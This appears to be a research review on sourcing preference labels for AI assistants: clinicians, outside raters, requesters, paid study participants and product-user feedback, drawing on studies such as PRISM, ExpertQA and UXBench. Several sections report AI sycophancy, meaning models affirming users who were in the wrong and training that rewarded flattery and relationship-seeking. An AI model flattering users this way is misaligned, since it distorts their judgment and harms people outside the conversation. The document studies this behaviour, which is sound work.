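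Psychiatrists and psychologists then reviewed more than 1,800 replies in difficult conversations, comparing an updated GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o. They found that GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesired replies in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar conditions, 52% fewer in those about self-harm and suicide, and 42% fewer in those involving emotional reliance on AI. On emotional reliance, OpenAI wants the assistant to encourage relationships with other people. Someone who says they would rather talk to an AI might give a low rating to a reply that does this, so here too the clinician and the requester could disagree for good reasons.

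The clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable. These percentages include agreement by chance. Two clinicians who each marked a random 30% of replies as undesired would still agree 58% of the time. OpenAI had chosen hard cases, which probably lowered agreement. When clinicians compare two models, disagreements in opposite directions can offset each other, but in training, the label for roughly one reply in four could depend on which clinician graded it.

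Clinicians can also lack important facts. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request that looks ordinary may mean something else if the person showed signs of distress earlier, perhaps in a separate conversation. OpenAI therefore had a model write short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can use for a limited time when there is a serious safety concern. Mental health experts helped decide when to create a summary and how much history to include. In tests that spanned several conversations, safe replies increased by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases involving harm to others.

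A clinician grading those replies would need the same history, since without it she might approve an answer that was dangerous for this person. OpenAI limits the summaries to facts about safety, so they could help her recognize the danger, but she would still have to guess which of two safe replies would comfort the person.

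## Personal advice

Someone who asks an assistant about a quarrel, a job or a debt knows far more about the situation than an outside rater does. But she may also want to hear that she is right, and the answer may hurt someone outside the conversation. Having no stake in a quarrel may be enough for a rater to judge the answer better than the asker can, whereas on medical questions a rater usually needs training to do so.

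### Knowledge and partiality

The philosopher John Stuart Mill made the classic case for letting people judge their own affairs in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that people care more about their own well-being than almost anyone else does, and that even the most ordinary person knows his own feelings and circumstances far better than an outsider can. Anyone who overrules that person has to rely on "general presumptions", which may be wrong or may not fit his case.

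A rater who doesn't know the asker's circumstances can misjudge personal advice. If a nurse asks whether to leave a well-paid job for one closer to home, a rater who values security may prefer the answer that tells her to stay, not knowing that she has savings and dreads every shift. John Stuart Mill complained that when the public judges how other people live, it often considers only its own preferences. Raters make the same error when they substitute their own tastes for the asker's.

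However, Mill was arguing against coercion, and a preference label only influences what advice people get. He had no objection to giving people unwanted advice, as long as they made the final decision, and he wished people could point out one another's faults more freely than politeness allowed. His argument therefore supports consulting requesters about their own circumstances, but it offers little support for training an assistant to say whatever they like to hear.

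He also limited the argument to adults' conduct that mainly affects themselves. He thought majority opinion about duties to others was often wrong but more often right, because the majority only had to judge how the conduct would affect people like themselves. He listed among the moral vices the egotism that "decides all doubtful questions in its own favour", and a quarrel raises many such questions.

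Psychologists have tested whether people reason more wisely about other people's problems than about their own. They call this tendency Solomon's paradox, after the biblical king who advised others well and managed his own life badly. *Do bystanders always see more than the players?* (Lin, Zheng and Wang, 2023) pooled 20 samples from six studies of interpersonal conflict. "Wise" reasoning here means habits such as considering the other person's perspective, admitting the limits of one's knowledge and looking for a compromise.

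People scored 0.317 standard deviations higher when they thought about someone else's conflict than when they thought about their own. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person thinking about someone else's conflict would outscore a random person thinking about their own about 59% of the time. The true effect may be smaller, because samples of more than 100 people showed less than half the effect of smaller ones, and Lin and colleagues had too few studies to check for publication bias.

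The advantage may also depend on culture. In *Awe and Wise Reasoning* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2026), it looked clearer among 239 Americans than among 230 Chinese participants. Participants in such studies usually reason about a close friend, whose situation they already know something about. An outside rater also has distance from the problem but knows much less about it.

### A debt between siblings

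In a made-up case, Maya writes that she lent her brother Daniel $2,000 a year ago, and that he hasn't paid any of it back but just posted photos from a beach vacation. She wants to bring up the loan in front of their parents at Sunday dinner and asks whether that would be wrong.

The assistant writes three answers. The first says her anger is justified and that speaking up at dinner may finally get her the money. The second suggests talking to Daniel alone and offering to let him repay her monthly. The third advises her not to bring up the money for now and to ask him how he is doing.

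| Person | Knows | Doesn't know | Picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya, who asked | She has already asked Daniel twice in private, and she needs the money for this month's rent | Daniel lost his job in the spring, and a friend paid for the vacation | Speak up at dinner |
| Outside rater | Only what Maya wrote | All of the facts above | Talk to him alone |
| Daniel, the absent third party | He has no job, a friend paid for the trip, and Maya has asked twice | Maya may not make her rent | Leave the money for now |

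The rater picks sensible general advice that Maya has already tried. Maya picks an answer that treats her rent as a serious problem, but it could humiliate Daniel and wouldn't produce money he doesn't have. Daniel picks one that protects him but could lead to Maya losing her apartment.

A fourth answer might serve both siblings better, but raters can choose it only if the assistant writes it. In that answer, the assistant could ask Maya whether she has already talked to Daniel and how soon she needs the money, and suggest that she find out why he hasn't paid before she involves their parents.

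By Mill's distinction, how long Maya can wait for the money is her own affair, and her judgment should carry the most weight. Whether to expose Daniel in front of their parents also concerns him, so her approval of an answer is weaker evidence that the answer is good. A developer can hardly ask Daniel, because he never agreed to take part and asking would reveal Maya's private conversation to him. His interests affect the label only if a rater thinks of them, and the rater knows him only from his sister's complaint.

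### Verdicts on who was in the wrong

On the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. Cheng, Lee and colleagues gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts whose writers the community had found to be in the wrong (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*, March 2026). On average, the models affirmed what the writer had done in 51% of the replies that took a clear position.

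One writer asked about leaving trash hanging on a tree in a park that had no trash cans. The top-voted human reply said visitors to such a park should take their trash home. GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable" and said the lack of trash cans was unfortunate, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

The community affirmed none of these writers, but only because Cheng and colleagues had picked posts with that verdict. Any judge who sometimes disagreed with Reddit would affirm a few of them. Occasional disagreement can't easily explain a rate of 51%, though, and the researchers found a similar result when they used crowdworkers' judgments instead of Reddit's. The models, which included GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 family, are now old, so the rate for current assistants may be quite different.

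Reddit's voters are also outside raters, and they read only one side's account, which someone like Daniel has no chance to correct. People tend to tell a story in their own favor, so a verdict against the writer is better evidence than a verdict for them. Cheng and colleagues used only verdicts against the writer. But a writer may also leave out a fact that would have helped them, as Maya did when she didn't mention her two earlier requests.

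*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes another test, which needs no verdict. Researchers present the same conflict from each side and count how often a model tells both people they are not at fault. The paper treats this as the clearest sign of excessive accommodation, because the two judgments contradict each other. But if each account leaves out something different, a careful human who read them separately might also excuse both writers.

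Using outside raters does not reliably remove this kind of flattery. *ELEPHANT* (2025), which introduced a test of how often models affirm users' actions and views, found that preference datasets used in training also rewarded affirming answers to requests for personal advice. Overly agreeable answers can still have other strengths. In *When AI Gives Advice*, the judges were outside experts rather than the people who had asked for advice, and they ranked AI advice above the top-voted advice on Reddit, both overall and for effectiveness.

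### How people rate answers about their own conflicts

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI for eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned each person to an AI set up either to endorse their actions or to disapprove of them.

In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts adapted from Reddit posts and read a single reply that endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Everyone then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how right they felt, how willing they were to repair the relationship and how good the reply was. Repairing the relationship could mean apologizing, taking steps to improve the situation or changing their own behavior.

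| Experiment | People | Felt in the right | Willing to repair | Rated quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with warm or machine-like replies | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined conflict, with replies labeled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

Each figure is the estimated effect, in points, of a sycophantic reply compared with a disapproving one. All nine effects were statistically significant. In the live chats, people who got the sycophantic AI felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the AI more and were more likely to say they would use it again.

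Participants who had received sycophantic replies were also less likely to apologize or admit fault in their letters to the other person (50%, compared with about 75% of those who had received disapproving replies). The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's perspective less often, which may explain part of the effect. Participants often described the sycophantic AI as "objective" or "fair", so they may not have known they were rewarding flattery.

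Training can magnify a difference as small as 0.46 points in rated quality. The confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so a random person from the sycophantic group would rate the AI higher than a random person from the other group about 59% of the time. If preference labels split the same way, the Bradley-Terry formula would give the sycophantic answer a reward advantage of ln(0.59 / 0.41) = 0.36.

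Ideal training with a weak penalty for moving away from the starting model (λ = 0.1) would raise that answer's share from 50% to about 97%. This is only a rough illustration, because each participant talked to one AI instead of comparing two. But the risk is real. OpenAI withdrew an overly agreeable update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

Participants in the experiments with imagined conflicts had no real relationship at stake, but they also rated the sycophantic replies higher, and by a larger margin than people discussing their own conflicts. The experiments differed in other ways, so the margins aren't strictly comparable. A rater who imagines being Maya will probably also enjoy hearing that her anger is justified, so a developer who tells outside raters to imagine being the requester may lose the detachment that made them useful.

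Being less willing to apologize is not always harmful, because sometimes the other person was at fault. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in a preprint of the study that they deliberately asked for ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts in the live experiment, and nobody established who had been right. The imagined conflicts are stronger evidence of harm, since Reddit's readers had judged the original writers to be in the wrong. The study also measured intentions, not whether anyone later made up with a friend.

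Another difficulty is that Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so some of the effect may come from the disapproving replies. They also found that people often took replies meant to be neutral as agreement.

### Three weeks of agreement

A later study did include a neutral AI, and used a second step to remove any validation left in its replies. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, ran five experiments with 3,075 people. In the longest, they assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic AI, a neutral AI, an AI that challenged their views, or no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks.

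The sycophantic group consistently found their conversations more helpful than the neutral group did and felt better afterward. But they were less satisfied with their social interactions with other people, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70 (a difference of 0.20 standard deviations). They did not spend less time with others. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by their AI, while the gap in the sycophantic group was 0.13 points. In a statistical analysis, this narrower gap appeared to explain about 41% of the difference in satisfaction.

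The loss is small, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure, though the researchers had listed it before the study began. The conversations were also about questionable actions, such as refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep, where agreement was most likely to matter. Still, someone labeling any single conversation would have favored the sycophantic AI and missed a loss that involved other people.

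In another experiment, 500 people talked briefly to all three kinds of AI about a personal situation, without being told which was which, and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A developer who asked these people only which AI they preferred would have wrongly taken their enjoyment of the conversation as evidence of better advice.

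In another experiment, with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a single conversation with a sycophantic AI did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral AI did. The difference that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore arise partly because disapproval makes people reconsider, and not only because flattery makes them more stubborn. For someone like Daniel, an answer that merely avoids taking Maya's side may not be enough.

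### Acting on the advice

Unlike the experiments above, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) followed up with people to find out whether the advice had helped them. The researchers, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, randomly assigned 2,302 people in Britain to talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about either a hobby or a personal problem involving health, careers or relationships. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked participants what had happened since.

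Among those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies. Over 60% followed it even when the stakes were high. However, *Tailored to you* (2026) reports an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted moral advice when the AI justified it badly.

Following the advice brought no particular benefit. Luettgau and colleagues combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, depression and similar topics into a single well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than those who had discussed a hobby, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up.

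The researchers also asked, "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" People who had followed the advice gave answers about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't, but the difference was just as large in the hobby group. Without that group, the study would have seemed to show that personal advice from AI works. People who act on advice may be more motivated, or more inclined to report good results.

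This study tests both requester labels and outside ratings, because each is partly a prediction that an answer will help. The requesters found the advice good enough to act on. For the outside judgment, licensed professionals graded sample answers for harm, and an AI model trained on their grades screened every message before participants saw it. The researchers reviewed the messages it flagged and found possibly harmful advice in only 0.09% of all the AI's messages. Yet advice that requesters were willing to follow and that met the experts' standard of safety did not necessarily produce a measurable gain in well-being over a chat about hobbies.

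Participants' first impressions were also an unreliable guide to what they did next. Right after the conversation, they rated how valuable and surprising the advice was and whether they intended to follow it. Intention and surprise predicted who later reported following the advice, but adding perceived value to those two ratings did not clearly improve the prediction.

The study is a weak test of preference labels in one respect: nobody chose between two answers, so it can't show that a requester or an expert would have picked the less helpful one. It also relied on people's own reports and covered one conversation with one model, after the researchers had filtered out harmful replies. A general well-being score may also miss what someone wanted from the advice. If Maya got her money back in time to pay the rent, the answer would have worked even if her mood hadn't changed three weeks later.

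One comparison shows that facts about the requester can improve an answer. GPT-4o received demographic details for a random half of the participants who discussed a problem, along with their answers to earlier questions about themselves and the problem. Compared with participants whose AI lacked this information, they followed the advice slightly more often (77.7% against 73.6%) and had slightly higher well-being at the follow-up, though their well-being was still no higher than the hobby group's.

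For Maya's question, such a profile might include her rent but not Daniel's lost job. A hindsight label would have a similar gap, since she could get her money, rate the advice highly and never learn how the dinner had hurt her brother.

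## Paying people to bring and judge their own requests

A developer can get labels from requesters by paying people to ask an assistant something and judge its answers, though some of these people may have no use for the answers.

### PRISM

Kirk and colleagues collected the PRISM data in late 2023. They recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. One group of 300 matched the US census by age, gender and ethnicity, and another matched the British census. For the rest of the world, the researchers ran 33 country studies with quotas so that countries with many Prolific workers would not dominate the sample.

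Participants first filled in a survey about their background, values and use of chatbots, and described in their own words how an AI should behave. They then held six conversations: two unguided conversations about anything they chose, two values conversations about something important to them (such as work, religion or family), and two controversy conversations about something that people around them disagreed about.

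A participant typed an opening message and saw replies from up to four of 21 models. She rated each reply by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that she couldn't see. Four scores give six pairwise comparisons and show how far apart she thought the replies were, though one person's 80 may be another's 60. She continued with the model she had scored highest and rated two new replies from it at each later turn. At the end she rated how much reasons such as good writing had mattered to her choice, and described what an ideal conversation would have been like.

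Each participant spent about 70 minutes on the task and was paid £9 an hour. Together they rated 68,371 replies in 8,011 conversations. Their wages came to about £16,000, or 23 pence per rating, so participants' pay is probably not the main obstacle to collecting requester labels.

People who asked nearly the same question still preferred different replies. In one cluster of similar prompts, seven religious and seven nonreligious participants asked whether God exists. No model suited most people. In the US sample, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favorite when shown with three others. Rankings changed with the type of conversation. The small open model Zephyr-7B did well on controversies but not in unguided conversations, and Claude 2 did the reverse, so researchers who choose the topics influence which model looks best.

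Kirk and colleagues then simulated using a small group's ratings to pick one model for everybody. Groups of ten were more likely than groups of 100 to pick a model that people liked less. When only men picked, everyone else tended to be worse off.

### Training on the participants' labels

Two years later, 530 of the participants returned for a test of whether training on their ratings had produced models they liked. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, had each of them talk to four models without knowing which was which:

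- Llama 3.1, as Meta had released it
- Llama trained further on everyone's PRISM ratings
- Llama trained on the same ratings, with a string of numbers for each participant that it had learned from that person's own ratings
- Llama with a written description of the participant in its instructions

Participants preferred both of the further-trained models to the other two. Learning from each person's own ratings added surprisingly little beyond pooling everyone's ratings. Part of the value of requester labels may therefore come from what requesters have in common, which would help a developer who can't track individuals. But the result doesn't show that private facts are unimportant, because ratings of replies about religion or travel would hardly reveal that somebody's daughter was born prematurely.

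The further training also made the models wordier, more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user, and participants rewarded all three traits. This fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that people favor agreeable answers when they label replies to their own prompts. The result doesn't fully test that conjecture, because nobody trained a comparison model on outside raters' labels of the same replies.

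### Community Alignment

In Meta's Community Alignment dataset, annotators judged answers to fixed opening prompts before writing their own. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the researchers had Llama 3.3 invent the fixed prompts as requests a user might make, so nobody had needed answers to them. They told Llama to avoid physical health, mental health and politics, among other subjects. Professional translators then translated the 1,146 English prompts into the other languages.

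When annotators wrote their own opening message, they followed PRISM's wording and raised something important to them. They also wrote every message after the first, even in conversations that began with a fixed prompt. An annotator could therefore start a conversation as an outside rater and be asking her own question by the second message. Anyone using the data to study requesters has to separate the labels by turn as well as by prompt.

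The dataset has 233,319 comparisons, two-thirds of them in languages other than English. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, against six in PRISM. Annotators explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. An explanation can reveal something the annotator needed but left out of the request, such as an answer short enough to read aloud.

The researchers were mainly concerned that a requester can choose only among the answers she sees. When models wrote four answers to an everyday prompt in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included an answer that reflected traditional values. When the researchers asked a single model for four answers that "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%.

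They then gave an AI judge a fixed preference, such as one for traditional answers, and had it label both kinds of sets. Models trained on the usual sets beat their original versions only about half the time by that judge's standard, so they had learned little. Models trained on the varied sets won between 55% and 96% of the time, depending on the method and the value. Human preferences are messier than the judge's one simple preference, but the limitation applies to people too. If all four answers advised Maya to talk to her brother alone, her label could not show that she had already tried it.

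### Specialists who judge answers for their own work

Someone who asks about their own field can judge an answer as the requester and as an expert. For *ExpertQA*, Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023) recruited 524 people from 32 fields, including medicine, law and music, all with formal training and at least three years of work experience. They asked each person for five questions that had come up at work or that they were curious about. After filtering, 2,177 questions remained.

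Six AI systems then wrote answers with citations. Each specialist marked an answer to her own question as useful, partially useful or not useful. She then judged whether each sentence was relevant and correct, whether the cited source supported it, and whether she would trust that source, and rewrote the answer to fix its mistakes. The whole process took almost 14 minutes per answer and cost about $3.50 at $15 an hour, more than ten times the wages for a PRISM rating.

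When GPT-4 answered without searching first, the specialists called 87–89% of its answers useful. But across all six systems, they were sure a sentence was correct only just over half the time. A single thumbs-up would have recorded that an answer was useful, but not that the specialist doubted parts of it. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that facts are hard to judge quickly, and they told specialists to spend no more than two or three minutes checking each sentence. Only one specialist judged each answer, so the researchers checked the judgments by relabeling answers to 60 questions in engineering and 60 in medicine, fields they knew themselves. On most of the criteria, they agreed with more than 85% of the specialists' judgments.

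The specialist who asks a question is often not the person the answer is meant to help. One question asked about treatment for a 48-year-old woman with cancer of the esophagus, and another asked for voice exercises for a teenager. A doctor can tell whether an answer would help her treat the woman, but not how the woman would feel about the treatment. The woman may also have been hypothetical, since the researchers required everyone to submit at least two hypothetical scenarios, and about 39% of the final questions contained one.

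The experts in the more recent *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* also judged answers to their own prompts, but graded each answer only as a whole. That probably takes less time than checking every sentence, but it doesn't show which sentences were wrong.

### Needed and invented requests

A paid participant may ask about fevers only because she has to type something. The father with the feverish daughter has to decide what to do tonight, so he has a much stronger reason to notice that an answer is too vague to act on.

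PRISM offers some evidence that the requests people make in a study differ in topic from their everyday ones. When asked what they normally used AI models for, participants most often named research overviews (49%), professional work (37%), creative writing (31%) and programming (27%). In the study, two-thirds of their conversations had to concern values or controversies, so they wrote a lot about abortion, gender identity and the Israel–Palestine conflict. The type of conversation significantly affected how often people raised 21 of the 22 topics identified. Recipes, travel and popular culture came up more in unguided conversations.

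Paid requests may also include less detail about the requester's situation. PRISM participants' messages averaged 13 words, while prompts on Chatbot Arena, where users are unpaid, average about 95 tokens. Some of that gap must come from Chatbot Arena users pasting in code and documents.

It is harder to measure how much paid participants need the answers they ask for. Kirk and colleagues concede that some participants may have deliberately continued with a bad model because they found an offensive one more entertaining or wanted to see whether they could make it break its rules. A person who needed an answer would have little reason to do that. Malaviya and colleagues call their collection a simulation of how specialists look for information, because they had no access to real logs of specialists' questions.

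Researchers can avoid invented requests by having people bring requests they have already made. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied whether assistants should use what they remember about a user. Participants extracted 100 of their recent queries by running a prompt in their own ChatGPT accounts. Each participant then compared pairs of new answers to 15 of those queries, in which one answer drew on facts about the participant and the other did not.

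The queries were therefore the participants' own, taken from their ordinary use of ChatGPT. But participants may no longer have needed the answers by the time they judged them. Someone who asked about a fever last month, for example, no longer has to decide what to do about it. The selection also changed the mix of queries, because the extraction left out those that depended on an attachment or an earlier conversation, and an AI model chose the 15 for which personal facts made the largest difference to the answer.

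### How often requesters agree with themselves

Ten of the participants in the memory study returned after three days and judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%.

| First choice | Comparisons | Same side three days later | Best possible match with one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 29 | 58.6% | 59–71% |
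| "Much better" | 46 | 73.9% | 74–85% |
| All | 75 | 68.0% | 68–80% |

The last column follows from the one before it. It estimates how often a perfect outside rater, who always knew which answer the requester tended to prefer, would match a label that the requester gave on one occasion. Suppose that she picks her usual favorite with probability q each time. Her two choices then agree with probability:

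q² + (1 − q)²

This equals 0.68 when q is 0.8, so the perfect rater would match 80% of her labels. The limit is lower if her uncertainty is concentrated in certain pairs. If she always repeated her choice on 36% of pairs and flipped a coin on the other 64%, she would also agree with herself 68% of the time (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5), but the perfect rater would match only 68% of her labels because nobody can predict a coin flip. Other mixtures give limits between 68% and 80%.

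This arithmetic assumes the two choices were independent and her preferences stayed the same. If participants remembered what they had picked, the true limit is lower. If some had changed their minds for good reasons, or said "about the same" the second time (which seems to have counted as a change), the limit is higher. With 75 comparisons, the 68% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and probably more because only ten people made them.

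An outside rater who matches 70% of requesters' labels may therefore be misjudging many requesters or hardly any. For example, some of the disagreement that Dong and colleagues found between an AI judge and PRISM participants may reflect the participants' own inconsistency. However, the test left out pairs of answers with similar ratings, which people probably find hardest to judge consistently.

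The same reasoning suggests that a model can match a person's labels more often than the person does when labeling the same items again. The memory study's reward model predicted 72.8% of strong preferences, which the paper describes as approaching participants' consistency of 73.9%. But a perfect predictor might reach 85%, so the model could still have considerable room to improve.

Wavering is mostly random noise, which a developer can offset with labels from more requesters. Asking the same person three times would also help if her choices were independent. If q is 0.8, the majority of three such choices would be her usual favorite about 90% of the time. But she would remember her earlier answers and get bored. The memory study instead discarded weak preferences and tested its models on the 291 strong ones out of 821 usable judgments, which gave cleaner labels but fewer of them.

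Scores from different people are also hard to compare. After PRISM, Kirk and colleagues wished they had asked for rankings or for how much money an answer was worth. In the follow-up, they asked participants to rank the models and to name the most they would pay for a weekly subscription. The payment was hypothetical, so participants could overstate it without losing money.

### Who takes part and what they leave out

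Good pay does not guarantee a representative group. Community Alignment's annotators earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education, but the group missed its demographic targets. People over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call, and 69% of the annotators in India were men. All annotators had to know some English because the instructions were in English, which probably made it harder to recruit people with less schooling.

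Meta's team ran a second round aimed at the missing groups and then selected 2,215 annotators balanced by age, gender and ethnicity within each country, but could not balance them by education. No such selection can include people who would never sign up for paid online tasks, some of whom ask chatbots about their health.

Private topics may be missing from the data. PRISM participants knew that the researchers would publish their conversations under pseudonyms. Some still wrote about intimate relationships and disputes at work, but a person who hesitated to mention a symptom could ask about travel instead, and the data would not show that she had held back. The memory study told both ChatGPT and the participants to exclude sensitive information.

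Researchers have tried two ways around this. The PRISM follow-up added a conversation type about emotional well-being, in which people could discuss their feelings or ask how to manage stress. This option makes such requests more common but, like PRISM's other instructions, may also prompt people to invent them. The memory study kept full chat histories off its servers and let participants edit the profile extracted from their accounts before they submitted it. This gives people control over what they share, but some will remove the fact that makes one answer better than another.

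Requesters also drop out, as raters did in Google's search study. In ExpertQA, Malaviya and colleagues split the judging into batches of one to three answers and paid bonuses when it took longer than planned, and 92% of the people who wrote questions judged at least one answer. PRISM got back only about 35% of its participants after two years, even at a higher hourly rate. Those who return may be those who enjoyed the first study, so they may judge the models more kindly than the others would have.

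A request normally has only one requester, so a second opinion must come from someone else. Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators each, which is useful for studying how much people differ, but at most one of each prompt's annotators wrote it. In PRISM's clusters of near-identical questions, every judge asked a version of the question themselves. These clusters work for questions that many people ask in the same words, such as whether God exists, but they would rarely contain another father with the same child and the same drive to the clinic.

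Paid requesters are no better than other laypeople at spotting errors. PRISM participants gave higher scores to longer replies and to numbered lists, although such features explained only 6% of the variation in scores. Kirk and colleagues warn that people may be unable to rate factual accuracy and may judge by formatting and first impressions.

Recruiting specialists, as Malaviya and colleagues did, solves this only for questions within the requester's own field. But their form had separate questions for whether an answer was useful and whether each sentence was correct, and different people could answer them. The father could say whether he knew what to do after reading the answer, and a pediatrician could check the list of warning signs.

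## Learning from the feedback of people using the product

The father with the feverish daughter is already using a chatbot and needs its answer, so a developer could learn from him without recruiting anyone. If he clicks a thumbs-down, that is explicit feedback, because he intends it as a judgment. He might instead just ask again in different words, which is implicit feedback because the developer has to infer his judgment from his behavior.

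### Turning reactions into training signals

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer, whereas most reward models learn from comparisons between two answers. To use these ratings, a developer can train a model to predict the probability that an answer will get a thumbs-up, and use that probability as the reward. Another method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), trains the assistant directly, without a reward model, to be more likely to write the answers that users liked and less likely to write the ones they disliked.

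A product can also show a user two answers to their request and ask which is better. The user's choice is a requester label. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists such side-by-side choices among the data the company collects when it tests a new model on a small number of users.

Coding tools are another source of feedback. When a tool suggests a few lines of code, the programmer can accept, dismiss or change them. A developer can treat acceptance like a thumbs-up and dismissal like a thumbs-down. An edit is more informative because it supplies a pair in which the programmer's version ranks above the tool's. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) cites a method by Gao and colleagues that learns from edits in this way. Acceptance is a weaker signal than it looks, since a programmer may accept code that is nearly right and fix it, which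 is faster than typing it.

Before a developer can use follow-up messages as feedback, an AI model reads the conversation and classifies each message as praise for the last answer, a rephrased request, a request for something missing, or a statement that the answer was wrong, with or without a correction. The developer can then treat the message as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or have a model rewrite the answer to address the complaint and rank the rewrite above the original.

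Interpreting users' messages is error-prone. In conversations that Liu and colleagues had labeled by hand, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback. Newer models probably do better.

### Sixty-five dislikes in 40,000 sessions

In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) counted signs of dissatisfaction in 40,000 sessions with a widely used Chinese AI assistant. Most of the researchers work on Yuanbao, Tencent's AI assistant.

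| Sign of dissatisfaction | How the researchers detected it | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Next request very similar in wording | 10,337 |
| Rephrase | Next request similar in wording | 4,773 |
| Skim | Next message came too soon for the user to have read the answer | 756 |
| Complain | Set phrases | 199 |
| Dismiss | Set phrases | 187 |
| Dislike | The user clicked the button | 65 |

Repeated requests outnumbered dislikes by about 159 to 1. An AI model double-checked the matches, but these signs are still ambiguous. Someone who repeats a request for a poem may just want another one. The skim rule flagged a message if it came within 30 seconds and in less than 0.15 seconds per character of the answer. For answers longer than 200 characters, only the 30-second limit matters, and a user who found what she needed in the first line could easily send her next message within that time.

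The researchers then tested whether AI models could predict users' reactions in 2,000 conversations. Half had positive feedback and half had negative, so guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | All cases | Good cases | Bad cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.3% | 89.1% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 85.0% | 65.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55.6% | 99.7% | 11.6% |
| Tencent's model, trained on user feedback | 77.2% | 82.1% | 72.4% |

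Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate of the 26 general models, and GPT-5.2 was the best at recognizing bad experiences, though it missed 35% of them. All 26 were better at recognizing good experiences than bad ones. Wordiness was the most common problem in the bad cases (34%), followed by an incomplete job (25%). Factual errors accounted for only 11%, so an AI judge that looks mainly for errors will overlook much of what annoys people.

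Tencent's model learned from 17,106 conversations with explicit feedback. Its overall lead over Claude Opus 4.7 is small enough to be due to chance in a test of this size. Its lead on bad cases is much clearer, but came partly from calling more answers bad, since it scored seven points lower than Claude Opus 4.7 on good cases.

Hong and colleagues also directly compared outside raters with real users, which is rare. Three people with experience in customer service call centers each judged 50 of the conversations, and they matched the user's feedback 66%, 68% and 74% of the time. With so few cases, each figure has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Users' own inconsistency must explain some of the mismatch.

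Agreement might be lower on unselected conversations. AI models had screened the test cases for how credible, severe and representative each failure seemed, which probably removed complaints that made no sense to an outsider, including those that depended on something only the user knew.

Judging answers written for one particular person may be harder still. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), researchers gave four AI judges the same material users had and asked whether each user had liked parts of a personalized research report. The judges did no better than always guessing the more common answer. On UXBench, though, telling models to work out the user's likely knowledge, goal and mood before judging raised accuracy by 4.5 points on average.

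Many unhappy users also give a developer only one chance to learn what went wrong. In a sample of 2,000 complaints, more than 83% of conversations ended right after the assistant responded with a poor attempt to make amends.

### Learning from complaints

For *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), Jin, Xu and colleagues, most of them at Meta, had an AI model sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. In 26.5% of the messages, users tried a request again and gave feedback, while only 1.25% contained praise. The researchers had a small Llama model rewrite each answer that a user had complained about, using the complaint as guidance. They then trained the model to prefer the rewrite.

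For each request without a follow-up, a reward model picked the best and worst of 64 generated answers, and this pair served as a preference label. The reward model's input also included a summary of the user's earlier conversations.

An AI judge imitating the user then compared Llama's answers with ChatGPT's original ones. It preferred Llama's 32.5% of the time before training and 52.0% after training on the rewrites. Training instead on answers that Llama had regenerated without seeing the complaints still raised the figure from 32.5% to 46.3%, so about 70% of the gain didn't depend on what users had said. Ten recruits also preferred the trained models to the untrained one, but none of the original users took part.

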